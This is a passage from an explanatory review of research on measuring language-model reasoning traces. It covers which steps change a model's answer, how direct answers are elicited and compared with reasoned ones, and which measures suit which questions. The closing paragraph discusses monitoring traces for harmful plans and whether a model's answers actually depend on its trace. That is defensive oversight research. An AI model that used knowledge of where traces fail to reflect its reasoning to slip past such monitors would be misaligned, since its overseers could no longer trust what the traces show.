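In one geometry solution, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem set-up, and later that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. The second remark led it to find a sign error and raised the probability of its final answer from about 52% to 94%. The first made no difference, although the two remarks look equally important.

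Du and colleagues called a step consequential if they were at least 95% sure that it had changed this probability by more than 10 points. Only 1.8% of the steps written by Qwen3-1.7B, with its thinking mode off, met that standard. They then asked other language models to find those steps by reading the text, and trained some models for the task.

Each judge's score was the area under its precision–recall curve, which is high if the judge ranks consequential steps above the rest. Random ranking would score about 0.02. Because of measurement noise, even a perfect judge could reach only about 0.6. The best untrained judge scored one-ninth of that. The trained judges scored between 0.18 and 0.32 on responses with wrong final answers, but at most 0.10 on responses with correct ones.

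The consequential step may be easier to identify in wrong responses because it is often the one where the model states its final answer. In a correct response, the reader has to find the step that solved the problem. Du and colleagues conclude that the text contains only part of the information about which steps matter.

However, a step can be necessary and still have no measured importance. In the pens problem, a capable model restarted just before "4 × 6 = 24" almost always writes that step again, so its chance of reaching 19 doesn't change. The reader who picked the multiplication may therefore be right about the logic of the solution. Measured importance depends on what else the model might have written, which a reader of one trace can't see. The judges in this study were language models with at most 32 billion parameters, so the result may not apply to human experts.

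Du and colleagues also found that, with thinking mode on, Qwen3-1.7B was likely to reach the correct answer from the first step onwards in 61% of responses, compared with 24% with it off. They describe such problems as effectively solved before the response begins. However, a high probability at that point shows only that the model will reliably solve the problem by writing a trace, and it may not have the answer yet.

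### What counts as a direct answer

When a model does nearly as well without a reasoning trace, researchers often conclude that it didn't need one. That conclusion depends on how they obtain the direct answer. They can ask for the final answer alone, or force one by writing the opening of the answer for the model and stopping it after a few words. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on 36 models. It also reviewed 20 published comparisons, 16 of which had not constrained the direct answer.

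The difference was large for Qwen4-Max, a commercial model run with its reasoning mode off. On MATH-500 problems with numerical answers, reasoning improved its accuracy by 2.7 points over requested direct answers and by 16.0 points over forced ones, mainly because the model often did not answer directly when asked to. 79% of its "direct" answers were longer than 16 tokens, the limit for forced answers. All 80 of the long answers sampled from across the tests contained at least one reasoning step.

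If long answers are as accurate as reasoned ones and short answers are as accurate as forced ones, then

gain over requested answers ≈ (1 − share of long answers) × gain over forced answers

For Qwen4-Max, this gives 0.21 × 16.0 ≈ 3.4 points, close to the observed 2.7. The correction also worked fairly well for the other models on maths. It failed on HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, where an answer can be long just because it is a long name.

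The problem is more serious because models ignored the request at different rates. On school maths, the share of long answers ranged from 0% to 100%. As a result, in about one pair of models in five, switching from requested to forced answers changed which model gained more from reasoning. Stricter instructions helped only partly. Models told not to show any working under any circumstances still gave long answers about a third of the time.

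Forcing an answer disrupts the model, which may account for some of the 16.0 points. Forced answers are still the better measure of what a model can do without writing its reasoning, but requested answers are closer to what a user would get by asking for the answer alone.

### Matching the measure to the question

| Question | Suitable measure | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Does a stored transcript contradict itself? | Agreement | Count missing or summarised traces separately |
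| Does the model apply the same standard both ways in a comparison? | Reversed questions | Remove ambiguous questions |
| Would a different trace have led to a different answer? | Dependence | Include traces with wrong answers |
| Can someone rely on the trace as a worked solution? | Validity | Test problems as hard as those in actual use |
| Which step changed the model's course? | Restarting the model from each step | A necessary step can score zero |
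| Is it worth paying for reasoning in a product? | Gain over requested direct answers | Use the product's own wording |
| Can the model manage without written reasoning? | Accuracy of forced direct answers | Check whether forcing disrupts the model |

Some uses need more than one measure. Someone monitoring traces for harmful plans does not need validity, because a plan can be readable in a trace full of errors. Agreement is useful but not sufficient. They also need evidence that the model's answers depend on its traces in the kind of task they are monitoring, because the same model can rely heavily on its trace for algebra and hardly at all for school science.
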